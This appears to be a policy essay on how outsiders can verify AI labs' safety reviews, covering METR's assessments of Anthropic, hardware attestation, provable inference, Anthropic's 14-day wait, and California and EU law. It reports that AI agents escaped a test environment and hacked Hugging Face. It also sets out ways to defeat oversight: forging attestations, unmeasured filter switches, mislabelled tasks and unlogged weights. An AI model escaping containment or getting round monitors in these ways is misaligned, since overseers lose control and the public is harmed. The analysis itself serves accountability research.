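The limits would be most harmful when an evaluator examines how a committee behaved. Suppose a member of the invented lab's committee tells an evaluator that she and a colleague read only the summary of the test report. Nobody wrote this down, and the lab has little reason to attest to it. Unless the document system records who opened the full report, the evaluator cannot confirm it independently. The evaluator would know that the lab had broken its procedure but be unable to say so. METR had more freedom at Anthropic, at least when reporting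 on research speed. According to Brinsa, METR's assessment included one researcher's account of how AI let people try many more ideas, and another's view that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

### Should readers have to trust METR's judgement?

Six weeks before the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued that evaluators should avoid putting readers in this position. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she contends that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so evaluators should spend their time producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant.

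Cotra gives three reasons. Labs could learn safety methods from each other in enough detail to try them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a lab would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one.

A dispute that followed METR's assessment supports her argument. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. He uses a simple model in which progress depends on research labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

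progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubles the labour and nothing else changes, progress is about 1.46 times as fast. The lab would probably then buy more computing power to test the extra ideas. If it doubles its computing power too, progress is twice as fast, but AI labour is no longer the only cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had confidently ruled out a different explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training. Readers can follow this disagreement because METR published an estimate and Tadepalli published a formula, but they can't settle it because some of the evidence METR used to weigh the competing explanations is redacted.

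Anthropic says it redacted some details because they would help malicious actors, and others, such as information on computing power and training, because they are commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is partly a safety argument, since if rapid acceleration is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could add to the danger. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but still thought the report was worth having with them.

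The difficulty is that Anthropic decides what to remove from an assessment of itself. A second evaluator could read the same confidential evidence and say whether it reached the same conclusion. This would be informative because METR's own team was not unanimous, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It would be a weaker check than publishing the evidence, but Anthropic's secrets would stay private if the second evaluator protected them.

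Neither of Anthropic's arguments gives much reason to hide how a review was conducted.

### Bank examiners

The writer SE Gyges argued in "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?" (September 2026) that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. Anthropic gave up its veto after the essay appeared, so the October terms address part of the complaint about authority.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though the company supplied free tokens (usage of its models) for the November assessment. In August 2026 METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it is unlikely to need any one lab's money. It does need the labs' permission to evaluate them, and a lab may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it. METR's criticism of the staff survey and of "less than two" suggests that this hasn't made it timid. But its reviews of October 2025, May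 2026 and November 2026 all agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. Anthropic may have been right each time. As Cotra points out, readers who can't see the evidence have to rely partly on METR's reputation to rule out the possibility that it agreed in order to keep its access.

Gyges's objection about staff is harder to answer. Two and a half people for 11 weeks is about 27 weeks of one person's work, which was enough to study one question closely but would not be enough to follow every release, internal model and unusual customer through a lab's review process. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

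Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. Both involve working on site with daily contact, but the powers are very different. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US government agency, for instance, can demand a bank's records, and the OCC can fine the bank or restrict its business. Federal rules keep most of what the examiners find confidential. METR can publish its findings but can't compel Anthropic to hand over a document or delay a release.

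Examiners with those powers still missed the scandal at Wells Fargo, where employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened possibly millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had a large team working inside the bank. In 2017 it published a review of its own conduct, which found that its examiners had known in early 2010 about some 700 whistleblower complaints concerning sales incentives but had not made the bank establish the cause. The public learned of the sales pressure from the Los Angeles Times in 2013. If the examiners had been free to publish, the public might have heard years earlier, but only if the examiners had thought the complaints important enough to mention.

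The case of Carmen Segarra is closer to an ethics review. She was a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, and she concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to change the finding, which the New York Fed denied. The dispute took place inside the regulator, and the public learned of it only after she sued in 2013 over her dismissal. In 2014, journalists published recordings she had secretly made at work.

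These failures suggest that evaluators at AI labs should ask about internal complaints every time, as METR did in October 2025. They also suggest that evaluators should report disagreement within their own team, so that a dissenter doesn't have to sue or secretly record colleagues to be heard. METR did this too when it disclosed that its November conclusion was not unanimous, though readers did not learn the dissenters' reasons in full.

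### Risk conclusions and the conduct of a review

METR's published findings are mostly about risk. It has assessed whether a model could sabotage research, whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's work, and whether the company's arguments about these questions are sound. A finding that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low doesn't show that Anthropic approved the model properly, because a careless committee can also approve a harmless model.

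Of the seven claims, METR has examined reasoning most closely. It has checked whether Anthropic's arguments supported its conclusions and whether the public version of a risk report matched the private one. No other method has achieved as much, but these checks cover only the reasons given in the report, and the people who approved a release may have had others.

METR has also found some evidence about existence and procedure. It read Anthropic staff's critiques of the risk reports, so it can confirm that internal reviewers wrote critiques, but not that they could have stopped a release. Its work on the survey was a small procedural audit of how Anthropic worded the questions, followed up on inconvenient answers and counted the results. Independence has received less attention, although the question about whistleblowing is relevant to it.

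METR has had useful evidence on timing and coverage but used it for another purpose. Brinsa considers the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful in the November assessment, because it lets METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. An evaluator could compare that date with the date of internal approval and report whether staff had the model before it was approved. An evaluator with a list of unreleased models could also calculate what share of them went to review, and publish only the percentage.

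Evidence that a review had an effect must come from after the decision. METR has attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents to find weaknesses in those systems. Such a test shows how well a safeguard works. If Anthropic's reviewers had made that safeguard a condition of approval, and the evaluator knew this, the test would also show whether Anthropic had carried out their decision.

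An evaluator with a company laptop could answer many of these questions in a few days if someone included them in the scope of the work. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could do that. It had the authority to request an external review of the August risk report, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

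## What can compute and usage records prove about a review?

Unlike the minutes of a review, which people write, computer logs automatically record when a model finished training, which accounts could use it and how many requests it answered. If a lab states that nobody uses a model before sign-off, these logs can show that this is false. At the invented lab, the server logs for Model M would show requests from three customers' accounts on Monday, a day before the committee voted.

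Engineers keep compute and usage logs for billing and repairs, not for the review, so a lab is less likely to have tidied them up than the minutes of its review meetings. But the lab controls the logs and could still edit or withhold them. A company that rents computers to the lab has separate records, such as invoices, that the lab can't change. Some researchers want hardware to produce evidence that even its owner can't forge.

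### How a chip vouches for its software

Hardware attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about the software it is running. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip measures the software by computing a hash of each program as it loads.
3. A verifier, such as a customer's computer, sends the chip a random number.
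4. The chip signs the measurement together with that number, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with a value published in advance.

Apple uses this method for the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It publishes the measurements of its server software, and the phone sends data only to servers whose software matches them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells AI services on protected hardware, addresses the related worry that customers can't tell whether an ordinary provider has quietly replaced a model with a compressed version, or whether the model can take in less text when traffic is heavy.

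The invented lab could build its filter against hacking requests into the measured software and publish the measurement. Removing the filter would then change the measurement. But if the sales team switches the filter off in a separate settings file that the chip doesn't measure, the measurement stays the same. The customer who asked for the exemption has no reason to report it, so an auditor or the cloud company would have to check.

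In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested the protected mode of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and found that it reduced speed by less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model.

A more serious problem is that the lab may own the machines. Attestation mainly protects customers from software on someone else's computer, and it is much weaker against a person who can open the case. TEE.fail, a paper released in October 2025, describes how equipment costing less than $1,000 was attached to a server's memory and used to extract signing keys from Intel's protected system and forge attestations. It also shows that this could undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A lab that wanted to deceive outsiders would have the physical access it needed in its own data centre. Attestation is more credible if another company holds the hardware and would lose business by helping the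 lab to cheat.

### Monitoring training runs

The idea of using chips to check whether AI developers follow rules about training goes back largely to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit wanted governments to be able to verify limits on large training runs, perhaps under a treaty.

In his proposal, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The lab keeps enough information about every run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model, to account for any fingerprint. Inspectors choose some chips, read the fingerprints and ask the lab which run each came from. They can repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether it leads to the saved weights. Governments also track who owns the chips, since inspectors can't examine a chip they don't know about.

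Suppose a lab's rules require its committee to approve any large training run before it starts. A fingerprint from March 3 would disprove a claim that the lab waited until the committee approved the run on March 10, and the inspector wouldn't need to read the committee's papers. The method works best for large runs because they occupy many chips for weeks. If a run used a fifth of the lab's chips, an inspector who checked ten chips at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that the run had used.

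No lab is publicly known to monitor its chips this way. Repeating the training is also hard, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. Mathematical proofs would avoid that difficulty, but they are still far too slow for a frontier training run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured VeriLoRA, a system for proving a light form of additional training. On a model with 13 billion weights, VeriLoRA took 44.7 seconds to produce a proof for 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while frontier models train on trillions of tokens.

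In the meantime, an auditor can make a simpler check by comparing the lab's own schedule of training runs with its approvals. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see both the allocation of computing power and the governance records, which would give them the dates of each run and its approval. The auditor would still be relying on a schedule that the lab supplied.

### Can a lab prove which model passed a test or gave an answer?

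A lab's reviewers may approve a model because it did well on a safety test. Outsiders usually have to trust the score, since the lab won't release the model and the tester may not want to release the questions, which the lab could use for training. Protected hardware can keep the model and the questions secret and release only the score. The lab loads the encrypted model, the tester loads the encrypted questions, and the chip signs a measurement of the program that runs the test. In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype called Attestable Audits and tried it on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

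*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method, in place of protected hardware. A lab would attach a proof to its test results so that anyone could confirm that a model with particular secret weights had produced them. Either method can make a score trustworthy, but neither shows that the committee saw it before voting.

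FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic collaborators, applies after a model's release. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) explains that users can't currently check whether a reply came from the model they asked for. A routing service might have substituted another model to save money, or an attacker might have tampered with the reply. With FlashProve, the provider first commits to a model and can then prove that this model produced a particular reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules about the pace of AI development.

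If the invented lab's committee had recorded the same commitment when it approved Model M, a customer could check that she was getting the approved model and not a stronger one that nobody had reviewed. She couldn't check the hacking filter this way if it was a separate program, because the proof would cover only the model.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures from Anthropic's test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. The provider spends about 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which then covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second, or a request of 1,024 tokens in a little over nine seconds. The proof for that request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

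The proofs cost far more than the answers themselves.

| Method | Tested on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protected mode on an H100 | Typical language model requests | Less than 7% slower in most cases |
| zkLLM | Model with 7 billion weights | 249–341 times an ordinary run |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 72 times ordinary use per chip, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
| FlashProve-Next | Model with 0.6 billion weights | About 103 times an ordinary run |

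These ratios understate recent progress, because *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* compared zkLLM with fairly basic software, while Anthropic compared FlashProve with a highly optimised server. *Sable* (2026) divides proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights in use. By that measure FlashProve is about 54 times faster than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a newer chip. *Sable* also points out that FlashProve's tests used a context of 1,024 tokens, at which one compute-heavy part of the calculation is still small. An AI agent doing research may need a context hundreds of times longer.

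*FlashProve-Next* (2026) limits the computing power needed for proofs by sampling. The provider commits to every response but proves no more than 1% of them, so proving takes at most about as much computing power as answering. If the responses to be proved are chosen at random after the commitment, a provider that substitutes another model 299 times has a 5% chance of escaping detection. Just collecting the data needed for later proofs cut the output of one small model by 1% to 13%.

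These proofs may keep getting faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026) describes existing systems as needing hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. The report of *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on AI verification, calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. But FlashProve is still a prototype. Its developers formally proved the protocol secure but don't promise that the technical paper, the formal version and the code match exactly.

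### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a waiting period that could be checked against these records. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the full commitment. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment. The company may lengthen it later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

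| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and date of the finished model | Anthropic, and a timestamping service if it seals the record | When the 14 days began | Use of nearly finished versions |
| Access permissions | Anthropic | Which teams could use the model | What they did with it |
| Request logs | Anthropic | Who used the model, when and for which project | Requests under a false project label |
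| Code history | Anthropic | Whether the model wrote code for its successor | Code that an engineer pasted in under their own name |
| Schedule of experiments | Anthropic | Whether AI agents running on the model started training experiments | Experiments on computers outside the schedule |
| Chip use and invoices | Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google | Whether total use exceeds what Anthropic's logs account for | The purpose of the work |

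Suppose a model finishes training on June 1, so the wait lasts through June 14. A single well-documented entry in the request logs showing that the model redesigned its successor's training method on June 5 is enough to prove that Anthropic broke its promise. If all six records show no such work, that is fairly good evidence that Anthropic didn't use the model for capabilities research on a large scale, but it can't rule out that an engineer asked the model for advice and remembered the answer.

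A relabelled task is harder to detect. Suppose that on June 5 a team asks the model for 20,000 difficult hacking problems, with software to score the answers, and labels the project "safety evaluation". Such problems can test whether a model is dangerous, but they can also train the next model to hack better. If someone copies them into the training data on June 20, after the 14-day wait has ended, the request log will still list only a safety project. The team might even have meant the label honestly at the time. To find the problem, an evaluator would have to trace the model's output for months after the wait.

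Anthropic could defeat the check by copying the weights to computers that none of the logs cover. The logs would then be accurate but irrelevant. The cloud companies' invoices would help if they could be added up precisely. If a lab had 500,000 chips, a 1% difference between its logs and invoices might be an innocent accounting error. But it would equal 5,000 chips running for the whole fortnight, enough to run 625 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy. An undeclared training run of frontier size would be much harder to hide in such a gap because it needs far more chips.

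Anthropic could use FlashProve to prove that an older model answered the researchers' requests during the wait, but not that nobody had also sent requests to the new one.

The promise's wording also leaves room for dispute. A model may be useful for research weeks before its training officially ends, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. Amodei describes AI's role in AI research as a spectrum, with "mundane and unremarkable" help, such as writing code to filter data, at one end. Read literally, the promise would forbid such code if it was for a more capable successor. Anthropic could prevent many disputes by publishing examples of permitted and forbidden tasks before the next wait begins.

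The public is unlikely to see the records, since Anthropic regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, but METR's embedded evaluators could read them and report whether the company kept its promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require frontier companies to have embedded evaluators. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists stolen credentials and access that continues after an evaluation ends among the dangers of letting outsiders into a lab's systems. A read-only copy of the logs for the 14 days would carry less risk than an account on the computers that run the model.

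Whether the wait is worth verifying depends partly on how much it achieves. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay AI able to fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally, finds 14 days almost absurdly inadequate. Perfect records could show that Anthropic had waited, but not whether it should have waited longer.

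Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dated fingerprints from the chips, or the cloud companies' records of which machines were working together, could show when the run began. A data centre's total electricity use would be much weaker evidence, because Anthropic's other research continues and could keep the same chips busy. An evaluator would also need a plan or chip reservation from before the announcement to confirm that the company had intended to start in November.

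### Microsoft's two reviews of Israeli military use

Microsoft has already had to use its records to work out what a customer was doing, with mixed results. In 2025, employees and journalists raised concerns that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud and AI services against Palestinians in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the claims internally and hired an outside firm that it did not name. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. On May 15, Microsoft said it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its Azure and AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza.

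Microsoft's finding of "no evidence" covered only the places it had been able to look. Microsoft said in the announcement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or other devices, or what the Israeli government did on clouds run by other companies.

On August 6, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Nine days later, Microsoft announced another review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions and services.

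Microsoft relied on its own business records for this review, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith explained that it didn't read the customer's files because it had promised to protect customers' privacy. A cloud company can learn from such business records how much storage a customer buys, where the data centre is, which AI services the customer pays for and what its own engineers discussed with the customer. But it can't tell whether the stored files are phone calls or payroll records unless somebody mentions it. Smith thanked the Guardian because its reporting had drawn on sources with information that Microsoft could not access.

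The two reviews don't strictly contradict each other. The May statement addressed targeting and harm, while the September decision rested on Microsoft's rule against providing technology for mass surveillance of civilians. But much of the evidence in the later review was of a kind Microsoft already had in May. Storage bills and engineers' emails became far more useful once the press told the reviewers what to look for. The Guardian also reported that some senior executives doubted whether staff in Israel had been fully open with the company, which would help explain what the earlier reviewers missed.

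An AI lab can often tell more about how its models are used than a cloud company can, because it may process and keep the actual requests to them. It can lose this advantage if it has promised a customer not to keep requests, or if the customer runs the model on its own computers. In those cases, the lab might be able to confirm that a filter was on when it delivered the model, but not that the customer left it on.

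Microsoft's records could also show whether the company carried out its decision, since the disabled accounts should have no activity after the cut-off. But they wouldn't show whether the surveillance ended, because the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre, according to the Guardian. It reported that the move took place in early August, within days of the article, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud.

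This makes usage records good evidence of timing and effect, though they don't cover what a customer does elsewhere. They can't show why Microsoft acted, because activity on the accounts would have stopped on the same day whatever the motive. Smith said the company was applying a principle it had followed for two decades. Critics could reply that it acted because of press coverage and protests by its own employees.

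## What can law and insiders bring into the open?

Microsoft decided how much to tell the public about the Israeli military's use of Azure. But California and the European Union now require AI developers to explain how they handle severe risks, partly in public and partly to officials. Employees who are willing to risk their jobs can reveal what a lab leaves out.

### What California makes a lab publish

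Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Under the final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, such a company must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the company's use of outside assessors and the internal governance that ensures staff follow the procedures. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and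 how much outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

A lab therefore has to describe its general review process but not individual reviews. If the invented lab's committee must vote before every release, the framework should say so, but the lab could keep the date of the vote, the count and the condition to itself. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It usually wouldn't cover a review of whether to sell a model to the police for surveillance.

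The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This resembles the "withheld" row in the invented decision log, except that an investigator can later ask for the original.

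SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer faces the same penalty for breaking its own framework, even if it never claims to have followed it. The invented lab therefore broke the law on Monday if its framework required a vote before any customer had access.

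Someone would still have to discover a violation. California has no equivalent of the FDA inspectors who visit research ethics committees, and the attorney general needs a reason to investigate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats California's choices in implementing the law as important well beyond the state.

The law also didn't cover the biggest incident of its first year. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin,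 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, made that request in August.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act isn't in force yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature then amended it to resemble California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Those rules might specify which facts about a review a lab has to report. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

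The EU's AI Act gives officials more information. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Companies must evaluate models that pose this risk, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

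Companies that signed the code's safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each covered model at about the time of release. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, list the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders' input informed the decision. European officials can therefore read why and how a company decided to release a particular model, an account that California doesn't require. Companies have to give the public only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

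The Commission can demand further documents, which could presumably include a committee's minutes, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine companies, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. That power is only four months old, so there is little to judge it by.

| | California | New York | European Union |
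|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | New state office and attorney general | European Commission |
| How long records must last | Five years for redacted material | Not compared here | Ten years under the code |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

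The New York penalty is the one given in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a different source of power over OpenAI, because they supervise charities and a nonprofit controls the company. In October 2025, OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring, and in return it made commitments about its Safety and Security Committee. The committee stays with the nonprofit and can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may observe its board meetings. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

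If OpenAI quietly dissolved this committee, as the invented lab did with its own, it would break a commitment to two state attorneys general, so the committee's existence is much easier to believe in than that of most such committees. But the commitments don't require OpenAI to publish how many cases the committee hears or what it decides. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

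After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders didn't know whether the committee had played any part. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on September 9 to ask when the committee had learned of the breaches and what role it had in overseeing the investigation. He also asked for any committee recommendations that OpenAI had rejected or not carried out. He described the committee as a body that makes recommendations, although by then it could also stop a release. A single senator can't compel OpenAI to answer these questions.

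Bonta had more leverage. His office subpoenaed OpenAI, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported, and he sued the company on November 16. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. The state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped.

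These are allegations. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that, according to the company, every major lab has identified. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Some of this evidence may become public, as Kolter's and Murati's testimony did. But a judge can keep trade secrets sealed, and a settlement could end the case before anyone testifies.

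Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Proof of suppression would be more relevant to an internal review than anything about the hack, because it would show what happened after employees raised objections.

### Parliament asks Anthropic for the full METR report

A British parliamentary committee has tried to see what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment of the company's research speed. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, first wrote to Anthropic on November 27 and gave it until December 4 to supply the complete report or justify each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

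Anthropic refused on the last day. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She did not explain individual redactions. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, and called it a trade-off the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee, and asked for a private copy by December 11. I think he has the stronger argument, because White's letter gives a reason to withhold the report from competitors but not from MPs.

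Anthropic could reasonably worry that the committee wouldn't keep it private. In November 2018, another Commons committee ordered the founder of a small software company, who was visiting London, to hand over his copies of internal Facebook emails that a Californian court had sealed. The committee published a selection in early December. The episode also shows that Parliament can order disclosure as well as request it by letter, at least from people within its reach. But its power to punish a refusal is weak in practice, and the Commons last fined anyone in 1666.

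The committee would learn mainly how fast Anthropic's research is going, even from a complete copy. It would need to ask for different documents to learn how the company approves a model.

### Bills before Congress

As of December 4, 2026, none of the three major frontier AI proposals in the US Congress had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so officials would have their own list of releases to compare with a lab's reviews, much as the FDA has a list of drug trials. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Blumenthal has separately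 proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he told Altman would make independent auditing mandatory.

### Which employees can speak, and to whom?

A subpoena works best when investigators know what to ask for, and often only an employee can tell them. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a problem, and from using contracts to silence them. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally and send monthly updates to the employee who made the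 report.

Suppose the invented lab's framework requires every committee member to read the full test report, and an employee who manages severe risks discovers that two members read only the summary. She could report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she told a journalist or METR.

She must also be an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The salesman who switched off the hacking filter probably isn't, and neither is a contractor who tests models. Other California laws protect employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a supervisor. But much of what an ethics committee decides would be legal whichever way it ruled. An employee who thinks the lab approved a cruel but lawful use has little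 protection if she makes it public.

European law is broader in some respects. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities failed to act on her report within three months or if the danger to the public is imminent.

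Anthropic's employees gained another legal route for reporting misconduct when the company went public on November 19 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). US law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, and the SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in a large case. If the company falsely claimed in a filing that a committee had approved every model, that might count as securities fraud, provided the claim mattered to investors.

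All of this helps most after someone has lost a job. A lawsuit can take years, and other labs may hesitate to hire the employee in the meantime.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

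OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

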